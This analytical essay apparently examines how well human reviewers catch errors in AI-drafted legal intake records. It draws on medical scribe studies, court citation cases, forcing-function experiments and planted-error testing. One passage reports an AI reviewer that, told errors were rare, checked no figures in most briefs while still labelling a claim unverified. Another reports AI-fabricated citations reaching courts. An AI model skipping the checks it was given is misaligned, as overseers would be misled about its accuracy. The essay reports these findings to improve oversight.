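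Socitm's *Magic Notes for adult social care* describes a trial in Swindon that covered 184 meetings and measured time savings and staff opinion. Swindon Borough Council's *Council completes AI trial to enhance Adult Social Care services* (2024) reports as its main result a 63% cut in the time social workers spent on assessments and case notes, a saving that would be larger if nobody checked the notes.

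No legal aid programme seems to have published the number of errors its staff caught during live AI intake. The San Bernardino plan describes a future workflow in which a staff member double-checks the client's eligibility before following up. The Stanford Legal Design Lab also mentions a chatbot at Legal Aid of North Carolina that answers common legal questions and had more than 21,000 conversations in its first year. That figure measures how much people used the chatbot, not whether its answers were right.

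### How much clinicians edit AI notes

Medical groups have published more about what happens to AI drafts. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month pilot in Hawaii in which 79 clinicians used an AI scribe for more than 25,600 notes. The clinicians themselves assessed 494 of the notes, about 2%. The table shows how much of each note they said they had to edit. The second and third rows are calculated from the published figures.

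| Share of the note that needed editing | Notes |
|---|---|
| None | 104 (21%) |
| Some, but less than a quarter | 309 (63%) |
| A quarter to a half | 42 (9%) |
| 51% to 75% | 26 (5%) |
| More than 75% | 13 (3%) |

These categories measure how much text was changed, not how serious the error was. Correcting the tenant's income from $1,200 to $2,100 would change only two digits, so the record would count as lightly edited.

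The clinicians gave one of the top two ratings to 87% of the notes for accuracy and to 83% for thoroughness. Harvey and colleagues acknowledge that self-audits are prone to bias.

Clinicians in the pilot may have misjudged their hours, so their reports of their own errors should be treated with caution too. The number who said they spent at least eight hours a week on records outside clinic hours fell from 25 to 6, but computer logs showed after-hours work falling by less than four minutes a day, a change small enough to be chance. The logs covered only the 45 heaviest users, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

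Judging by the logs, clinicians also seem to have had little time for checking. Heavy users spent 5.6 minutes per appointment on notes, down from 7.1, while the average note grew by 7% to about 6,100 characters. That is roughly 1,000 words, or about four minutes of reading at an ordinary speed, so a clinician who read the whole note would have had about a minute and a half left for corrections. Clinicians can skip familiar parts of a note and remember much of the visit, so the short time doesn't prove careless review, but it makes it unlikely that many of them went back to the recording.

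### Why a low edit rate is ambiguous

An office could easily take a low edit rate as a sign that its AI system works well. The share of values that reviewers change is

edit rate = e × H + (1 − e) × F,

where e is the share of values that are wrong, H is the catch rate and F is the false alarm rate. The office can observe the edit rate, but many combinations of the other three numbers produce the same result. The following invented example has 1,000 values and no false alarms.

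| | Good system, careful reviewer | Poor system, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 25 | 100 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 20% |
| Values changed | 20 | 20 |
| Still wrong after review | 5 | 80 |

Both offices have an edit rate of 2%, but one is left with sixteen times as many errors as the other. A falling edit rate is just as ambiguous, because the system may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking.

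A fairly small audit could distinguish these two offices. A second person who compared 200 unchanged values with the recordings would expect to find about one error in the first office and 16 in the second. But in the Hawaiian pilot, the scribe company deleted recordings and transcripts after 30 days, so an office with a similar contract would have to do its audit within that time.

Williams makes the same point about acceptance rates, which can be high because the tool is reliable or because the reviewer is lenient. Yet a playbook in a 2026 report by the New York State Bar Association tells legal aid organisations to track the percentage of outputs that reviewers accept the first time. The figure is useful for planning staff time, but using it as a target would reward paralegals for not objecting.

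### What review removed from dictated notes

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies of AI documentation, correctly reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. This much more encouraging result, which writers sometimes cite, took two rounds of review by different people.

*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) followed 217 notes that 144 physicians dictated in 2016. Software turned each dictation into text, a professional transcriptionist edited it, and the physician then reviewed and signed it. To find the errors at each stage, Zhou and colleagues made their own careful transcript of each recording. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone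 read the note and so affect the patient's care.

| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Total number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The number of significant errors fell by 91% after the transcriptionists' edits and by 49% after the physicians' review. These are net figures, because a reviewer can also introduce errors. An intake office where one paralegal reads the finished record has nobody working from the recording, as the transcriptionists did. The 49% is therefore a better guide to what such an office might achieve than the fall from 63.6% to 7.8%.

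It is still a rough guide. With only 41 errors left to find, the physicians' true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to nearly two thirds. Their job was harder in one respect, because the transcriptionists had presumably fixed the obvious mistakes. But each physician had dictated the note and knew what it was supposed to say, while a paralegal who reviews an AI interview wasn't part of the conversation.

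Some of the surviving errors were visibly marked. When transcriptionists couldn't make out a word, they left a mark for the physician to replace. Sixteen signed notes still contained these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many marks physicians did replace, so the catch rate is unknown. But reviewers may also fail to act on a "source not found" label on a legal intake screen.

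In another note, the physician had prescribed oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician restored it. The instruction still made sense without it, which is probably why nobody noticed the omission.

The physicians' edits also show that an edit isn't always a correction. The physicians made stylistic changes to a third of the notes and added information to more than a quarter. An intake log that records only whether a paralegal changed a field would not distinguish improved wording from a corrected date.

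Two annotators whose only task was to find errors separately marked the same 33 notes, and each missed about 22% of the errors the other found. Most of the errors that only one annotator found were minor wording changes, but the published totals may still be slightly low.

### Time saved and errors missed

Zhou's notes came from older software designed to transcribe every word, whereas an AI scribe selects what to include. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, argue that nobody has shown that human review works for these newer tools in practice. Review can protect patients only if clinicians are able to find the errors and look for them. Studies of scribes in use measure time, workload and burnout, so they don't show that either condition is met.

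The largest study that Raka and colleagues cite followed 8,581 clinicians at five academic medical centres. Those who adopted a scribe saved an average of 13 minutes per eight hours of scheduled time, while resident physicians, who are still in training, saved 94 minutes. The people with the least experience of spotting errors thus saved the most time, and the study didn't count errors in the notes they signed. If intake follows the same pattern, new volunteers might save the most time, and an office might have the most reason to check their work.

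Raka and colleagues also argue that writing a note makes clinicians sort out what matters, whereas editing a fluent draft encourages them to accept it quickly. A paralegal who types up an eviction interview herself might similarly pause over the tenant's lack of heat and ask whether it belongs in the case. This seems plausible, but no intake study has tested it.

Their criticism is fair for the deployments described here, none of which reports a catch rate. Simulations have begun to measure catch rates, including the one in which physicians missed two thirds of the faulty replies to patients. The dictation study shows that an organisation can also measure the errors that remain after review in real records, if it keeps the recordings and pays someone to listen to them.

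### Fabricated citations in court filings

Court cases provide another kind of record, one of errors that got past everyone who should have caught them. Damien Charlotin's AI Hallucination Cases database collects cases in which AI-generated material, such as a citation to a judgment that doesn't exist, reached a court. Williams gives two totals for 2026, more than 1,500 in the paper's summary and over 2,293 in its main text. The higher number is probably more recent.

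In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case in a federal court in Mississippi, the law firm had a written policy requiring lawyers to verify AI output independently, but one of its lawyers still filed documents with hallucinations. The lawyer then had to take training courses on AI tools. Williams blames the policy for not specifying how much verification the tool and the task required. That explanation is less convincing for invented citations, since a lawyer only has to look each one up. A simpler possibility is that nobody looked them up.

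The database can't show how often review fails, because it has no count of the errors that lawyers caught before filing. If it contained 2,293 filings with fabricated citations, lawyers who started with 10,000 such drafts would have caught 77% of them, while lawyers who started with a million would have caught 99.8%. The true catch rate would be lower in both cases, because some fabricated citations have presumably reached a court unnoticed.

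Williams cites a study of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which the share of text that a detector flagged as AI-written rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. With that much more AI text in filings, the number of failures could rise even if reviewers caught a larger share of the errors, so growth in the database isn't proof that lawyers have become more careless either.

Fabricated citations are also among the easiest AI errors to check, because a legal database will show whether a case exists. Williams describes a test in which software systems looked for errors planted in legal briefs. They reliably found nonexistent cases and mismatched names, but not wrong page references or misdescribed judgments. The system with the highest catch rate found 83% of the errors, but more than half of the citations it flagged were correct.

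A lawyer can look up a cited case in a database, but an intake reviewer has no database for checking a tenant's missing heat or her "14-day notice". Lawyers who let fake cases through may therefore not be unusually bad reviewers, and intake staff might do no better.

Intake errors are also less likely to come to light later. In court, the other side has a reason to check the citations and the judge can look them up, but nobody does this for an intake record. If an office turns a tenant away because her income was recorded incorrectly, she may never learn why, and no public database will list the mistake.

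### What the professional rules require

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) tells lawyers to understand an AI tool's "capabilities and limitations" and to verify its output. According to Williams, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, and lawyers can check less when earlier testing gives them a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". They may also rely on other people's expertise.

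This flexibility makes sense, but it is risky for an office whose "earlier testing" consists of its reviewers' approvals. If those reviewers were inattentive, they would make few edits, and the office would conclude that the tool was reliable and check even less.

New York's rule, 22 NYCRR Part 161, took effect on 1 June 2026. It permits AI use and includes a model rule that individual judges may adopt. If a judge has adopted it, anyone who files a document must "carefully review" AI-assisted material and "independently ensure" that it contains no "fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes, or other material". A signature certifies the review, and the court may impose sanctions if the review was inadequate.

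The model rule applies to court filings, so it would normally cover an intake record only when the record's contents go into court papers. The "14-day notice" could then count as fabricated material, but the omitted heating problem would not, even though leaving it out might cause the tenant to lose a claim. Lawyers' general duty of competence may still cover such omissions, but the model rule's wording directs reviewers' attention to what is in the document.

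### Williams's critique and the case for the rules

Williams argues that these rules require review without evidence of how well it works. Williams says existing studies of legal AI measure how often particular tools fail at particular times, but not how serious the failures are or how likely someone is to catch them. Without that evidence, institutions rely on policies, training courses and small private pilots.

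Much of this work then falls to organisations with little capacity for it. The New York playbook tells each legal aid provider to establish its own error rates. At a hearing for the same report, the general counsel of a legal services organisation said the sector needed to find out, among other things, how well generative AI can conduct intake. He had no comparative legal studies, so he drew on data from medicine.

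The criticism is mostly right for intake but too strong for legal work as a whole. The Default Assistant trial measured how many defects reviewers caught with and without AI, but a legal aid office can't use that result to estimate how often its paralegals will catch a wrong notice date.

There is also a good case for having such rules before the evidence is available. Courts can't wait for researchers to measure every tool, and the tools would have changed by then. The New York City Bar Association deliberately kept its guidance general for that reason. A duty to review also gives the client a particular person to hold responsible. For citations, lawyers can do what the rule requires, and Williams agrees that they have adequate tools for it. Even imperfect review is worth having, since physicians removed about half of the significant errors that had reached them.

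The disagreement is largely about why reviewers miss errors. The threat of sanctions may well change the behaviour of a lawyer who doesn't look up a case because she is in a hurry. People in the maze experiment accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they had more money at stake. But a stricter duty to review the record won't help a paralegal who reads all of it carefully and misses the heat problem because the record doesn't mention it.

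An intake rule could address some of this by requiring specific checks instead of asking staff to be careful. For example, staff could have to compare the income and notice date with the recording, and read the transcript for problems that have no field in the record. An office could tell whether staff had opened the recording, though not how closely they had listened. The checks would also take up some of the time the office adopted AI to save, so a programme with a long queue of callers might reserve the full check for urgent cases and for applicants it is about to turn away.

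## Trials of forced checks, second reviews and planted errors

A rule requiring specific checks is useful only if people who follow it find more errors. Researchers have tested several such measures on other tasks, though apparently none on intake records.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested answers and gave reasons, but picked the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others faced a cognitive forcing function, a hurdle designed to make them think. They had to decide first and could then revise their answer, or had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

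| Result | No AI | Suggestion at once | Suggestion after a hurdle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, the hurdles more than tripled the share of right answers, but people without AI still did much better. The three hurdles had similar effects, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a simple delay.

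Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the hurdles must have led to more wrong answers when the AI was right. The rounded figures imply that accuracy on meals where the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%, which could be chance. If the same shifts applied to 100 extracted values, 5 of them wrong, a reviewer would correctly handle about one more of the wrong values but mishandle nearly five more of the correct ones. That would be worthwhile only in fields where a missed error does serious harm.

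In intake, a reviewer deciding first would find the income in the transcript and type it in before seeing the AI's figure. This is close to double entry, which left far fewer errors than visual checking in the data-entry experiments. Deciding first may also work better in intake than it did with meals, because reviewers can usually find the answer in the tenant's words, while the participants judging meals had to rely on what they knew about food.

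Even a 30-second wait on every field would add 20 minutes to a 40-field record, which is too long, so an office might require the wait only for income, notice date and household size. The office should also check for an "approve all" button, since *Think Before You Accept* (2026) describes batch acceptance as the default in most commercial AI writing tools.

Participants also rated the designs with forced checks as more complex, and they tended to give lower ratings to the designs that helped them most when the AI was wrong. *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of 19 veterinary radiologists, compared showing the AI's findings immediately with showing them after the radiologist had made a provisional decision. It suggests AI may help most when it disrupts people's work least. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) similarly warns that too much disruption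 can add mental effort and make people perform worse.

Forced checks don't always work, either. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy mental effort. Buçinca and colleagues found a similar difference on the harder part of their task, choosing the best substitute as well as the right ingredient. When the AI was wrong, the hurdles raised success from 2% to 11% among people who like thinking hard, but made no clear difference for the others. An office therefore can't assume that a forced step will make a reluctant reviewer careful.

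### Checklists of likely errors

In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists and engineers to judge a language model's answers about their own papers. The experts first criticised the answers freely, then went through a list of questions about types of error.

Without the list, only one expert noticed invented citation details, such as false authors or page numbers, and only by chance, after spotting a mistake in their own name. With the list, eight experts found such details according to the paper's table, although its text names only five. The experts could easily have checked these details from the start but hadn't thought to.

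A reviewer might miss the tenant's "14-day notice" for the same reason. A checklist question such as "Where does the client say what type of notice it was?" would make her search the transcript for words that aren't there.

The list helped less with omissions. Eight experts had already complained without it that an answer missed a paper's main point, and only one raised this with the list. The experts could see what was missing because they had written the papers. A paralegal who wasn't part of the interview doesn't know what the client said, so her checklist would have to name the subject, for example by asking whether the client mentioned repairs.

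The list always came second, so some of the improvement may come from looking at the same answers twice. The study reports no catch rate. The answers came from Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023 whose errors may have been easier to spot than those of current systems.

General warnings may do less than specific questions. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) tested this on an AI reviewer that could check nine figures in a business brief against company filings. When Lijo told the reviewer that 3% of drafts contained an error, though the true rate was 30%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs. After Lijo added an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's accuracy as unverified, in 26 of 40 briefs the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified but still checked nothing. People may respond differently, but the result is a reason to ask reviewers for a specific check instead of more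 care.

### Draft One and blanks that officers must complete

Draft One, software from the body-camera company Axon, drafts police reports from body-camera audio. It leaves placeholders for missing details. Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives* gives the example of a placeholder for the "justification for issuing a warning instead of a citation".

Axon says officers must fill in these blanks before they can copy or submit the text. According to Police Magazine, officers can also remove a placeholder without adding anything, and the digital rights group EFF (2025) notes that this can be done quickly. Boston College's *Generative AI* (2025) describes a second device, dummy paragraphs that officers have to delete.

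Nobody seems to have published a test of whether either device helps officers catch errors. Axon's comparison concerns the quality of the reports, not whether officers catch errors in them. EFF argues that Axon designed Draft One so that there is "no meaningful way to audit" how officers use it. The ACLU (2024), a civil liberties organisation, calls the placeholders a "purported" safeguard, which seems fair until someone measures their effect.

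A blank can draw attention only to information that the software has detected as missing. Recording "3" and leaving the month empty would help with the tenant's notice date, but it wouldn't show that $1,050 is the future rent. Similarly, an officer who deletes an obvious dummy paragraph has shown only that they found that paragraph.

Locking the record until someone fills the blank would prevent one failure seen in the dictation study, where physicians signed notes that still had marks for missing words. But a hurried paralegal could type "November" for the same reason the AI did. The form should also accept "client did not say" and create a task to call the client.

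### Three ways to find omissions

An office could look for the missing heat complaint by running a second extraction, having the reviewer read the transcript before the record, or reading the record back to the tenant. The table shows what each check could reveal.

| Remedy | The tenant mentioned the heat | She never mentioned it | The transcript is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second extraction | Yes, if the system picks it out | No | No, if it uses the same transcript |
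| Transcript before record | Yes, if the reviewer sees that it matters | Only if she knows what to ask | Only if something looks odd |
| Reading back to the client | With an open question | With an open question | Yes, if the client notices |

The second extraction should start from the transcript without access to the first record. It also needs a field for "other problems", because two systems that fill in the same form are likely to leave out the same facts.

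Using a different model probably helps as well. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 and all the systems together caught 93, but running the same model again found nothing new. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper.

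Those AI reviewers saw only the edited papers, much like a paralegal who sees only the record. A second extraction would use the full transcript, so it should be more likely to find missing facts. It would also produce some differences that aren't errors, which a person would have to resolve. Litvak didn't measure false alarms.

After resolving the differences between two systems, reviewers still need to check the rest of the record. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation of benefit payments, cases flagged by AI received no ordinary review afterwards. Failing to correct flagged errors therefore harmed the combined method's results more than the AI missing errors did, because ordinary review could still catch the missed ones. In intake, a paralegal might correct the rent amount that two systems disagreed about and close the record without noticing the information about heat that both had missed.

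Reading the transcript first avoids that risk, as long as the paralegal writes down the important facts before she opens the record. If the record left out "no heat", she would still have it on her own list. But a 3,000-word interview takes about 12 minutes to read, which adds considerable time to the review.

Because the tenant knows what happened to her, reading the record back lets her correct mistakes made by an interpreter or speech recogniser, which neither of the other methods would reliably reveal. But the wording of the question matters. In what survey researchers call dependent interviewing, an interviewer repeats an earlier answer and asks whether it still applies. This makes the question easier to answer, but people may confirm a wrong answer because agreeing takes less effort than working out the right one.

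The risk is probably greater for a frightened client who assumes that the office has her details right. "Is your income still $1,200?" invites a yes, while "How much do you earn in a month?" makes her supply the figure again. Staff could ask open questions about the few facts that decide the case and quickly confirm her telephone number. They should also ask "What else is wrong with your home?", since a tenant who is asked only about her eviction may not think to mention the problem with her heat again.

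### Planted errors at airports

An office can plant errors to test whether any of these measures raises the catch rate. The idea goes back to at least 1964. Schwaninger and Wales quote a suggestion from that year that artificial signals could make people monitoring radar and industrial inspectors more efficient.

Airports now routinely test baggage screeners with planted items. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, explain that software adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to the X-ray images of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and learns at once whether the software had planted it. The system records the share of planted items that each screener detects.

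Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted items that 728 screeners at a European airport had seen over four years. How well screeners detected these items predicted how well they did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. This is good evidence that planted errors can measure a real skill, at least at airports.

Ranking individuals takes a lot of planted errors. Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. About 100 planted items per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the items weren't too easy. A standard formula predicts the reliability r₂ of a test k times as long as one with reliability r₁:

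r₂ = k × r₁ ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r₁).

With 20 planted errors instead of 100, k is 0.2 and the reliability falls to about 0.32. This estimate is only a rough guide, because paralegals may differ from one another more or less than screeners do. It suggests that a small office should use 20 planted errors to judge its review process, not to decide which employee needs retraining. A paralegal who reviewed 2,000 records a year, with one planted error in 4% of them, would need 15 months to reach 100 planted errors.

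Planting errors can also change how carefully people check. People are more likely to miss rare targets, and airports use planted items partly to make targets less rare. Lijo's AI reviewer also checked less when errors were rare. It checked nothing in three quarters of the briefs when the prompt truthfully gave an error rate of 2%, but it checked every figure when the rate was 10% or more. If planted errors make paralegals more alert, a catch rate from a test week may not apply once the planting stops.

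### Are planted errors as hard to catch as real ones?

Planted errors can be too obvious. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 airport X-ray images with planted items. The screeners judged that 34% of the images contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to recognise such images could score well on planted items without being as good at finding real weapons.

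Tests of AI reviewers show a similar pattern. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve models reviewed computer-chip designs and missed 28 of 504 real bugs, but only 9 of 504 planted ones in the same designs. One likely reason is that a planted bug often changes a single visible symbol, while the code around and including a real bug written by a language model all looks right.

A planted error may also leave clues elsewhere in the document. Lijo's AI reviewer caught 89% of errors that replaced a figure with another company's, which made the same figure appear twice in the brief. It caught 44% to 67% of other kinds of error. In an intake record, a planted income could likewise look suspicious because it no longer matches the household budget.

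The results depend partly on how difficult the planted errors are. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found that AI systems generally caught more errors when the errors were more blatant. Litvak's first set of errors was so basic that the models caught nearly all of them, and creating harder ones required deleting text as well as altering it. An office that plants only misspelt names could report an excellent catch rate even if its reviewers miss every invented notice type.

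An office should probably base planted errors on its own past mistakes. It should look for these by comparing old records with the recordings, as well as checking the log of corrections. Some planted errors should be omissions. The office can delete a relevant fact from a record and see whether the reviewer restores it.

### Removing the errors afterwards

A tenant could lose her home if a planted notice date stayed in her record. It is safest to plant errors in copies of closed records, though reviewers may realize they are being tested. If an office plants errors in live records, its software should store the original values separately, keep the altered record out of conflict checks and court forms, and restore the original values before anyone relies on the record. It is best to exclude urgent cases.

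The original value may also be wrong, so it still needs checking after the planted error is removed. If the system had extracted the wrong rent, for example, the planted error replaced that value before the reviewer could check it. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, a screener who found a planted item had to examine the image again without it. An intake reviewer should likewise check the restored field, even if she missed the planted error.

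### Estimating how many errors remain

Suppose an office plants 20 errors and its reviewers catch 14. The catch rate is 70%, but with only 20 errors the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 85%. If reviewers also corrected 28 real errors in the same period, the estimated total is

28 ÷ 0.70 = 40 real errors,

so about 12 remain in the records. The interval for the catch rate would allow anywhere from about 5 to 30.

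This estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones. If reviewers caught only 50% of the real errors, there were 56 and 28 remain. Someone must also confirm that the 28 corrections fixed actual mistakes, because false corrections would inflate the estimate. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker reported 316 possible mistakes in 60 published papers, and human researchers confirmed 263. The checker caught 60% of 90 planted mistakes, so dividing the confirmed count by 60% gives about 438 mistakes in those papers. Counting every report would have given 527.

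Pooling different types of error can mislead too. Suppose 10 of the 20 planted errors were wrong digits, all of which reviewers caught, and 10 were invented months, of which they caught 4. If the 28 real corrections consisted of 12 digits and 16 months, the estimate by type is

12 ÷ 1.0 + 16 ÷ 0.4 = 52 real errors.

That leaves 24 in the records, twice the pooled estimate. Ten planted errors of each type are too few to measure each rate precisely, but enough to show that a pooled rate of 70% may hide a problem with months.

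An office can also estimate the total without planting anything, by comparing two reviewers' separate corrections in the same way as two paralegals' lists of relevant facts. If one reviewer finds 20 real errors and the other 15, with 10 in common, the estimated total is

20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30 errors.

Together they found 25 different errors, which leaves about 5 that neither found. The estimate depends heavily on how many errors both found. If that number were only 8, the estimated total would be about 37 or 38, with roughly 10 still unfound.

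Shared blind spots make this estimate too low, as they do with the lists of facts. If neither reviewer questions an invented month, 10 such errors would bring the true total to 40, but the formula would still give 30. The seven omissions that every system missed in Litvak's test show how this could happen with AI reviewers too.

Planted errors can reveal a type of error that both reviewers miss, if the office thinks to plant that type. Two reviewers can find types that nobody thought to plant, so using both methods on the same sample would be more informative than using either alone. Neither method would count a heating problem that the tenant never mentioned.
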